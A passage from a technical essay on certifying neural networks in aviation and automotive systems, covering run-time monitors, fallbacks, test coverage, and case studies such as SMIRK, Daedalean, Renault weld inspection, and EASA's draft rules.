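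An alarm is useful only if violated assumptions usually make the system unsafe. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also bound the chance that the system stays safe when its assumptions fail. Let e₁ be the chance of safety in a run that the verified model cannot reproduce, and e₂ the chance of safety in a run that the model can reproduce but that violates the assumptions. The chance of safety when the assumptions fail is at most e₁ + e₂.

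Simulations tested the method on an underpowered car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%, so most violations mattered. The product of the two monitors' outputs predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the better single monitor.

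However, in its worst confidence range the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in both cases. More cautious calibration removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The paper suggests using such monitors for early warning rather than to make the final decision on safety. I agree, because an 18-point error is far larger than the rates in the risk bound.

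The product rule also treats the assumptions as independent, and the paper warns about violations with a common cause. Their effect depends on the formula. If safety requires both A₁ and A₂, and the two tend to fail together, they also hold together more often than the product suggests, so the rule underestimates safety. If the system needs only one of two sensors, and these tend to fail together, assuming independence overestimates safety. With two sensors that each work 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together, for example because fog blinds both.

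### An assumption about the network: Boeing's TaxiNet

Engineers can also treat the network's own behaviour as an assumption. TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

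Nobody can verify the network for every image the camera might take. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore leave it out of the analysis. They model only the controller and the aircraft's movement, and allow the network's estimates to take any value. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out every estimate that would make an unsafe state unavoidable. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, whichever network produces them.

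The simplest version divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges. The aircraft starts in the middle strip, pointing straight ahead. If a wrong estimate makes it turn right, it moves into the right-hand strip, pointing right. The next estimate has to produce a left turn, because going straight or turning right again would break one of the limits. Any estimate that produces a left turn is acceptable, even if it is wrong.

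This is a precise requirement for a perception network that does not depend on defining a taxiway in pixels. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such requirements to specify its networks. A monitor can also check the assumption at run time with very little computation. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the monitor has 7. With 101 strips, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and a laptop generated the monitor in 82 seconds.

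The monitor receives only the estimates, not the aircraft's true position. It works because its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of strip and heading that the model aircraft can safely reach, so it in effect tracks the position from the commands given so far. If wind or wet tarmac made the real aircraft move differently from the model, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Frequent alarms are a more immediate problem. The probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The chance of an alarm within the first two steering decisions is about 8%, calculated from the error frequencies published for the simplest version. A system that stops the aircraft this often is of little use, even though a taxiing aircraft can stop safely in many places.

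A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), tried a milder reaction. It extracted rules from the network's internal signals that predict errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed. The network put the heading in the right range for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the calculated probability of breaking a safety limit fell.

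The published code allows ten failed images before an abort. If images fail independently, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. The study assumes that they do, and that operating conditions never change, but low sun shining into the camera could spoil all ten images.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest checking local stability at run time if the check is fast enough. Linear bounds took about 3 milliseconds per test point for the Airbus stress predictor, so a system with a similar network could attempt a proof for every input. The monitor would then accept exactly the inputs proved stable, which removes the mismatch between accepted inputs and proved ones.

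### Showing that tests cover the ODD

Tests provide good evidence about harm inside D only if they include the conditions that matter. EASA asks applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how. Stefani and colleagues' procedure divides the ODD into cells and counts a cell as covered if it contains at least one test. They applied it to a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each cell combines ranges of the height difference between the pilot's aircraft and another aircraft, the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft and the time τ until the two aircraft are closest.

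Before counting, they remove cells that cannot lead to a collision. The height difference can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a difference of 100 feet or less counts as a near collision. With τ in seconds, a conflict is therefore possible only if the height difference is at most:

h = 100 + 53.3τ feet

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet, so cells with a larger difference drop out, as do cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

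These rules reduce the number of cells from 192,000 to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations, but these fell in only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows how few cells a large dataset can cover. The most useful output is the list of 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

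The study made a much larger reduction, from the full grid of 55.3 million cells to 192,000, by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the previous advisory. Even complete coverage of the remaining cells would therefore provide no evidence about cases where the other aircraft climbs.

Engineers should not use coverage tests to calculate a failure rate. Coverage tests give a rare cell the same weight as a common one, but the 3/n rule is valid only if each condition is tested in proportion to how often it occurs. A firm therefore needs one test set to find gaps and another to estimate the failure rate.

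### Falling back on a table

The risk bound is easiest to satisfy when engineers know exactly where the network is wrong and have the right answers for those inputs. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid system of this kind. The official ACAS Xu table serves as the specification, so an advisory is correct if it agrees with the table.

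They divided the possible encounters into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, verification tools tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there matched the table's advisory for at least one corner. A fast, incomplete tool took about 15 minutes to settle the easy boxes, and complete solvers took 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The system stores the boxes that failed, together with their table entries. In flight, a check module tests whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

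Within the ODD, this monitor distinguishes inputs in D from those outside it without error, and the fallback is correct by definition. But the proofs covered only encounters at the same altitude, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. These make up 304,000 boxes, whereas the full space has about 37 billion. The check is also weak where the corners of a box have different advisories, because the network may then give any of those advisories anywhere in the box.

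*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* examines how practical such designs are, using two simplified open-source systems. It corrects the networks point by point on a grid instead of proving anything about boxes.

| | Turn advisories | Climb and descent advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
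| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. A poor network would need more corrections, but the system would still be correct. But the guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system replaces the actual encounter with the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points.

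The study compares these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that the real system's tables need, but the real system is much larger than the ones studied. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advisories for the same grid points, and at this scale the networks save no memory over such a list. At one byte per advisory, the list would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the networks and corrections need together. The study estimates that a better storage format would reduce the system for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the corresponding list to 17 MiB.

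Networks with stored corrections could save memory at full scale. According to the study, covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, so a plain list would need more than 1 GB per part. If the networks were still right at 99.65% of the points, the system would have to store only about 4 million corrections for each part.

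Networks may not be that accurate on the real tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the original tables. Where the table required no manoeuvre, the networks matched it 92 to 99% of the time. Where it required a turn, which is when accuracy matters most, they matched it only 57 to 70% of the time. A hybrid system built on these networks would have to rely on the table for 30 to 43% of the encounters that require a turn.

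Boniol and colleagues replace the network with a binary decision diagram, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the encounter, with identical parts stored only once. The diagram reproduces every advisory exactly and takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for each original table. They estimate that a network with its corrections would need at least 65 MB. The diagram stores only the final advisory, without the scores behind it, so it cannot handle encounters with several aircraft. The networks in the safety-net study have the same limitation because they also learned only the best advisory.

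If a firm already has a complete reference table and needs only the final advisory, I see little reason to use a network. A camera-based system has no such table, so its fallback has to be another sensor, a safe stop or a person.

### Blind spots that all three methods share

A wrong requirement can get past every check. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from the original ACAS Xu proofs on the tables themselves. Four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables, including several that researchers had proved for some of the networks. Either the tables or the requirements contain mistakes, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which to treat as correct. A hybrid system that agrees perfectly with the tables will violate these four requirements too. An OOD detector would not help, because the violations can occur on ordinary inputs.

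Unrepresentative data can bias the network and the monitor in the same way. Suppose a firm collects all its bearing data on a test bench where a soft bracket absorbs part of the vibration. The network learns lifetimes that are wrong for real machines, and the monitor learns to treat the weakened readings as normal. The test data come from the same bench, so measured accuracy is high. A proof that more vibration never increases the predicted lifetime would still be valid but would not reveal that the estimates are wrong for real machines.

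The same data often provide the figures for the risk bound. If one input in 50 is outside D, rather than one in 1,000, the missed inputs add 100 in 100,000 to the bound instead of 5. Data from another site or another make of sensor are therefore more valuable than a larger sample from the same source.

The fallback can also do harm, which adds another term to the bound:

P(alarm) × P(harm | alarm)

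With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the system uses the fallback for about 2.1% of inputs. If the fallback does harm once in 1,000 uses, it adds about 2 in 100,000 to the risk of harm. Now suppose engineers lower the alarm threshold, so that the monitor misses only 1% of the inputs outside D but flags 10% of ordinary ones. The risk from missed inputs falls from 5 to 1 in 100,000, but the risk from the fallback rises from 2 to 10 in 100,000, so the more sensitive monitor makes the system less safe overall.

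Engineers may also overestimate the fallback by testing it in good conditions. Fog that triggers an alarm may blind the backup camera too. If a loose vibration sensor triggers the alarm, switching to a conventional formula that uses the same sensor does not help. A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation.

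## Industrial projects that applied the methods together

Weld inspection at Renault was a comparatively easy place to introduce a learned component because the fallback is a person who already does the job, yet quality managers still hesitated. In the projects on emergency braking and on detecting other aircraft, the fallbacks left less room for error. A fourth project, for the European aviation regulator EASA, tried several methods on the same aviation tasks.

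### Renault's weld inspection

The network classifies a photograph of a weld on a car body as OK, KO (defective) or "unknown". An operator inspects the weld unless the result is OK, so only an OK result saves an inspection or can let a defect through.

IRT SystemX, the research institute behind the Confiance.ai programme, reported in March 2024 that Renault had already shown the system to be feasible. But quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds. Their reluctance was probably due to the legal aspects of user safety. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation says these are why a person inspects the welds today, even though human inspection is slow and sometimes inconsistent.

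In response, the programme's partners applied their tools for robustness, explanation and monitoring to the weld network, in the first end-to-end evaluation of the Confiance.ai method. The explanation tools show an operator where the network found a defect, so the operator can check the weld faster. IRT SystemX's announcement gives no figures for this evaluation. The best-documented part is CEA-List's test, which ranked candidate networks by their stability under blur.

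A public competition on the same task is much better documented. It ran from March to September 2025 with Renault's support, according to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025). The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* combines six scores:

| Score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 30% | Cost of errors, F1 score and speed |
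| Robustness | 25% | F1 score under blur, brightness changes, rotation and translation |
| OOD monitoring | 20% | AUROC on images in which the weld is hard to see |
| Uncertainty | 15% | Whether the stated probabilities match the error rates and help to reduce costs |
| Generalisation | 5% | Performance on weld types left out of training |
| Drift | 5% | Performance and OOD detection as images gradually get worse |

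The scoring gives no points for proofs or explanations, although the foundation lists explanation among its quality criteria. A network can also reach a high AUROC, and so a high monitoring score, without anyone deciding how many good welds it may send to the operator. The organisers classed images as OOD when a person could not see the weld well enough, so a sharp photograph of a new kind of defect would not count.

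The competition's cost table shows when "unknown" is the best answer. Passing a defective weld costs 3,000 and passing a good one costs 0.4, while "unknown" costs 41 for a defective weld and 20 for a good one. If p is the probability that the weld is defective, OK is cheaper than "unknown" when:

3,000p + 0.4(1 − p) < 41p + 20(1 − p)

This holds for p below about 0.66%. Because 1.4% of the welds are defective, which is above that threshold, a network that can extract no useful information from a photograph should send it to the operator.

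Renault's written rule is stricter than the cost table: a defective weld must never pass as OK. Of 1,000 welds, about 14 are defective, and answering "unknown" to all of them would cost about 20,300. A network that passed every good weld but missed six of the 14 defects would cost about 18,600. By this table, a firm could therefore save money with a network that breaks the rule on almost half of the defective welds.

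More than a thousand submissions raised the overall score from 30 to 85, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The organisers scaled the scores so that a solution with 2.5 to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in OOD detection would get about 90. A score of 85 is good progress for a competition, but a solution at that level is still far from catching every defect.

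The association now looks after the programme's results, which include more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools. Air Liquide, Safran, Thales and three other organisations led a one-year preparatory phase that produced about 30 open-source releases. The association was founded in Brussels in September 2025, and more than 30 organisations had joined by November. For 2026, the association planned to recruit more members, add their tools to the collection and contribute to standards. Neither the association nor IRT SystemX reports that Renault has decided to use the network on critical welds.

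IRT SystemX reports a deployment at Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count its outdoor stock. The counting network was trained mainly on sunny daytime images and did worse at night and in rain. Engineers added a program that cleans up each image before it reaches the network, for example by removing raindrops. This halved the counting error at night and brought accuracy above 98%. The decision to deploy was probably easier because a wrong count costs money but doesn't injure anyone.

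### SMIRK's pedestrian emergency braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete assurance case for an emergency braking system. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The partners, which were the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering companies, followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of evidence.

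SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The system works in five steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds.
2. A network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and restores that part of the image. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object as OOD.
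4. A set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection survives these checks, the car brakes at full power.

An alarm from the monitor prevents braking, and the driver is the fallback. Borg and colleagues wanted to avoid two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for one who isn't there. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract a sudden emergency stop. The requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres but to make at most one false detection per 1,000 images.

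Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. These showed cubes and pyramids, as well as a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all images at that distance, whether or not they show a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
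|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone fails the limit on false detections, so the safety case for SMIRK depends on the monitor, which rejected every cube and pyramid. The network's false detection rate of 0.21% understates the problem, because 96% of the images within 80 metres show a pedestrian. In the 5,880 images that do not, the network detected a pedestrian about 5% of the time.

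The monitor also rejected 2,762 correct detections, or nine for every false one it removed. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were of the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures appeared in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show him within 50 metres. On that estimate, the monitor would cause the system to miss him in about 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues checked this limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. One of their robustness requirements is that the system must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

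An earlier test had not revealed this problem. It used a different man and woman, with spheres and cones as the other objects, and the monitor removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones. The autoencoder had learned from three human figures, two in business or business-casual clothes and one in casual clothes, so it may have treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

For the last row of the table, Borg and colleagues apply a different limit from the one in the written requirement. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% and conclude that the system passes. Under the 1% limit, the network passes alone but fails with the monitor.

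A single false alarm can also have lasting effects, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This rule prevents the system from reversing its rejection of a cone, but it could also disable braking for a person until the driver reacts.

When the monitor's autoencoder received the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The team therefore gave it only the area around the detected object, which may make it worse at detecting unusual weather. At close range, the monitor could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so SMIRK switches it off for anything less than 10 metres away.

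The team tested robustness across different groups of pedestrians and in varied traffic scenarios. People partly outside the camera's view were the hardest to detect; the network found 84% of them, and the monitor lowered this to 78%. To test the whole system, the team picked 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. They added 13 scenarios with other objects, then repeated all the scenarios with every number changed at random by up to 10%.

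SMIRK braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hardly slowed before the impact. The system never braked for a nonexistent pedestrian. But only four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker, too few to estimate how often the monitor would prevent braking for him.

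Borg and colleagues left out formal verification because testing was much more mature for networks like theirs. They also left out deliberate attacks, which the automotive safety standard they followed does not cover. Fog, darkness and dirty lenses were outside the operational design domain (ODD). Their robustness results therefore cover variation in people and movement, but almost none in image quality.

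### Daedalean's detection of other aircraft

In a joint project from July 2020 to May 2021, EASA and Daedalean studied a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid others. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles, a neural network marks the aircraft it finds in them, and a conventional tracker joins the marks from successive images into tracks. The system supplements existing equipment that relies on compatible devices in the other aircraft. Detection can be very hard. Cima and colleagues show an image in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel, and mention traffic cones that the network consistently mistook for helicopters.

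The argument for the network uses a statistical bound. Its average error on new images is at most the error measured in development plus a margin, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. The bound holds only if the new images come from the expected distribution, so Cima and colleagues propose three kinds of run-time check:

- **Operating conditions.** Altitude, speed, location and time of day should follow the expected distribution.
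- **Image quality.** Brightness, contrast and the variety of pixel values should stay within range, both in the whole image and in parts of it. Glare in one corner can hide an aircraft even if the rest of the picture is good.
- **A learned detector.** An autoencoder or a similar model looks for differences that the simpler checks miss.

The second check is still needed after software corrects an image's brightness, because a dark picture that has been lightened may contain less information than one taken in good light.

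Each check reduces a tile of 786,432 values to a few numbers. If those numbers are unusual, so is the image, but an unusual image can also produce ordinary numbers. Cima and colleagues therefore ask engineers to estimate how often the monitor would miss OOD images. They describe the monitor as a design and give no measured alarm rates.

The safety assessment shows why it matters whether the system detects its own failure. Cima and colleagues rated the loss of traffic detection when the system only advises a pilot and when it sends its output to an autonomous flight computer. In the table, "threat" means another aircraft on a collision course.

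| Loss of traffic detection | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous flight |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning, no threat | minor | minor |
| With a warning, threat present | minor | hazardous |
| No warning, no threat | major | hazardous |
| No warning, threat present | hazardous | catastrophic |

When a pilot is flying, a warning reduces the most serious case from hazardous to minor, because the pilot can look out of the window. In autonomous flight, a warning reduces it only from catastrophic to hazardous, because there may be no other way to see the threat in time. A monitor with the same detection rate therefore reduces severity much more when there is a pilot. These ratings also assume that pilots stay as alert as they were without the system, which is optimistic if the system works well for months.

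Some engineers propose to accept an unproven network as long as a trusted monitor can switch to a trusted fallback. Cima and colleagues reject this as a general solution:

- A simple safe state may not exist. Stopping is usually safe for a taxiing aircraft, but perhaps not on a runway.
- Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. A monitor that could reliably tell when the network had missed an aircraft would itself have to find aircraft.
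- Even a perfect monitor only reveals failures. It does not make the network do its job.

The published report concludes that the network, the tracker and the OOD monitor together need a high level of assurance. I find this convincing for aircraft in flight, but less so for a weld station, where sending every doubtful photograph to an operator is an adequate safe state. The report omits the fault tree and the assurance levels of the individual parts because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the monitor contributes to the final risk figure.

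### MLEAP's comparison of methods

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out a two-year project for EASA. They studied three tasks, described by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, whose summary dates from May 2024:

- **Transcribing air traffic control instructions.** The target was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise, speed or accent.
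- **Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft.** The target was 95% accuracy.
- **Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.** The network had to match the ACAS Xu tables completely.

The project summary reports gaps between experimental results and what the applications need, but it doesn't state how close each network came to its target. Galibert and colleagues warn that even 95% accuracy is not very informative until engineers know how the errors are distributed. A damage detector that misses 5% of dents at random poses a different risk from one that misses every dent on a particular surface.

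The partners considered three groups of methods for evaluating robustness. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods on large numbers of test inputs, and formal methods on solvers or abstract interpretation. Numalis makes Saimple, a commercial tool that uses abstract interpretation to measure how far an input can change before a network's output becomes unstable. The table gives part of the partners' assessment.

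| Task | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stability of the finished network | possible, with limited confidence | suitable | suitable |
| Measure bias and variance | poorly suited | suitable | poorly suited |
| Explore rare, difficult cases | for specific scenarios | suitable | possible, alongside statistics |
| Bound the states a system can reach | not suitable | not suitable | suitable |
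| Scale to large networks | needs people | by sampling | only locally |

This assessment was made in advance, so it does not rank the methods by experimental results. Numalis also has a commercial interest in formal methods, although their limits are clearly listed in the table. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as practical. They report that experiments on the aviation tasks and on cases from space, cars and healthcare supported this advice, and that the experiments confirmed and extended the findings of ForMuLA, the earlier project on bearing estimates.

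Another result weakens an argument that the Daedalean project relied on. The partners tested statistical bounds on the gap between a network's error on its development data and its error on new data. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. A camera system such as Daedalean's is likely to use a deep network, so engineers may not be able to calculate a useful bound for it.

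Second, the partners identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but found no tool that could isolate even some of them. Tests on tables and images gave useful hints that an expert had to interpret, while tests on speech helped little. Incomplete data is also a problem for OOD detection, because an autoencoder flags whatever was missing from its training data as unusual, as SMIRK's may have done with the construction worker.

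In MLEAP's recommended process, engineers first check the data against the ODD. They then develop and train the network and test its generalisation and robustness, returning to the data if the network falls short. They repeat the performance checks on the hardware that will run the network, and again whenever the system's requirements change. Galibert and colleagues add that some of the robustness methods can also monitor a system while it runs, but the summary gives no alarm or detection rates.

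### Which method carried the evidence

| Project | Formal proof | Robustness tests | OOD monitor | Measured gain from combining methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault competition | not part of the score | four image disturbances | scored without a threshold | none |
| SMIRK | omitted as less mature | groups of pedestrians, varied scenarios | autoencoder | network with and without monitor |
| Daedalean and EASA | statistical bound in the safety assessment | error checks on parts of the ODD proposed | three kinds of check proposed | none |
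| MLEAP | mainly around individual inputs | statistical and empirical | possible use of robustness methods | none in the summary |

Most of the evidence for Renault and SMIRK came from tests. Proofs played a larger part in ForMuLA, the Airbus stress predictor and the Thales study of satellite wheels, where the networks took measurements or histograms as input. This difference mostly corresponds to whether the inputs were photographs or numbers.

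The reason Borg and colleagues gave in 2022 for avoiding proofs is weaker now, because verification tools can settle some questions about much larger image networks. The tools still cannot prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, but engineers could try to prove that slight changes in brightness never push an image of a pedestrian above the alarm threshold of SMIRK's autoencoder. Such a proof may be feasible because the autoencoder has only a few layers, and it would be useful because a false alarm prevents braking.

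Of the four projects, only SMIRK published a measured comparison between one method and a combination. The Renault organisers published scores for two equally accurate solutions, whose answers they had constructed by hand to illustrate the scoring. The solution with added trust mechanisms scored much higher than the one without. Airbus's chain of attacks and proofs saved computing time but gave the same verdicts as the complete solver alone.

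Firms have reasons to limit what they publish. Daedalean withheld parts of its safety analysis. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The SMIRK team removed most references to who contributed what, and warned that legal discussions can stop such projects completely.

SMIRK's comparison covers single images, but the hazards are collisions and unnecessary stops. The team ran the complete system only with the monitor on. SMIRK's code and data are public, so other researchers could run the same encounters with the monitor on and off, include many more people in work clothes, and count how many collisions the monitor causes for each unnecessary stop it prevents.

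## What certification rules ask of each method

The SMIRK team wrote its own limits for missed pedestrians and false detections, then judged its own results against them. A firm that wants to put a learned component into an aircraft has to convince a regulator, and most of the written expectations are still drafts. The most detailed ones come from EASA. A joint European and American committee is writing a standard for aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The international standards body ISO has documents on neural networks, road vehicles and functional safety, and the EU's AI Act sets general duties across industries. These texts differ in legal force:

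| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | binding law | in force since August 2024; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 | binding once EASA applies it to a project | final since April 2022 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance | published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | draft guidance | comments closed in August 2026 |
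| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | draft rules | comments closed in March 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft voluntary standard | publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods | voluntary standard | published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods | draft voluntary standard | draft issued in December 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 | voluntary documents | published in 2024 |

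Guidance can become binding in a single project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), the special condition in the table, requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. EASA issued it after receiving a proposal to embed a neural network in a system up for certification. Its stated legal reason, which did not include robustness, was that the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

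### EASA's objectives and the three methods

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper consists largely of numbered objectives. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. Five objectives concern the three methods most directly. The last column applies each to the bearing network.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Bearing network |
|---|---|---|
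| DA-02 | Write requirements for the component, including monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) and detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs | Raise an alarm at v = 0.1 and t = 0.6 |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | More vibration never raises the estimate |
| LM-12 | Verify the model's stability over the whole ODD | Noise of 0.05 moves the estimate by at most 0.5 at every reading |
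| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including OOD and adversarial test cases | The estimate stays usable under heavy noise or with a loose sensor |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | Rounding moves the estimate by at most 0.025 |

**DA-02** puts OOD detection among the first requirements, before anyone trains a network, so a firm has to plan for the monitor from the start. The objective is right to list ODD monitoring and OOD detection separately, because a range check catches a vibration reading of 1.3 but misses a hot, quiet bearing whose readings are each within range. DA-02 doesn't specify a detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the applicant has to propose both.

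**LM-10** is the natural place for functional properties, but EASA recommends testing for it and does not mention proofs. Engineers should also confirm that test cases cover every requirement. One test that raises v from 0.6 to 0.8 at t = 0.5 would nominally cover the vibration requirement, but the bearing network passes that test despite its fault among colder bearings.

LM-12 covers the whole ODD, but the anticipated evidence is a set of verification cases for normal conditions, edges and corners. For the bearing network, engineers can meet the objective across the whole ODD. In each of its four linear formulas, the absolute values of the coefficients of v and t add up to at most 9, so noise of 0.05 can never move the estimate by more than 0.45. Nobody can do the same for a large camera network, so the applicant has to argue from a sample, and much of that argument depends on the choice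 of ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the ODD crucial for this reason and says it also guides how engineers select their data.

Objective **LM-13** draws on all three methods. Its test cases include conditions such as snow and fog, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and adversarial cases that no requirement covers. The applicant has to decide what counts as passing an OOD case, since either a correct output or an alarm could be acceptable. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they appear limited to local evaluations in current research. It also suggests using a mixed-integer solver to find adversarial inputs and retraining the network on them.

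That view from March 2024 still holds for neural networks that process camera images, but it is too cautious for small networks that read a few sensors. Verification tools now prove or disprove properties of ACAS Xu and simple controllers over wide ranges of inputs.

Formal methods have their strongest role in IMP-06, where EASA expects specific verification methods to be necessary and gives formal methods as its example. Proof suits this objective because engineers compare two versions of one network and need no correct answers. They first list the properties to preserve and the tolerances. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted model. EASA also says graphics processors will need new guidance, because the existing hardware guidance does not account for their specific features.

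Issue 2 left several of these means of compliance open until MLEAP delivered its results. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024) followed two months later. However, the project's statistical bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, so the generalisation objectives (LM-04 and LM-14) remain hard to meet for deep networks.

### What the newer drafts change

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal's scope as AI that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2), built with supervised or unsupervised learning.

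In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Firms would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI held to the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. If "black box" means that nobody can trace how a network reaches its output, this position would exclude most neural networks that process camera images from such use, however well they performed in tests.

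The proposal is not yet binding. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend many regulations, including those on aircrew, air traffic management, drone traffic and aerodromes.

According to EASA (2026), proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, published in June 2026, extends its scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, in which a person may be remote or absent. These additions make the evidence harder to produce. In many Level 1 systems, a person can overrule a wrong output, and Level 3 may remove that fallback.

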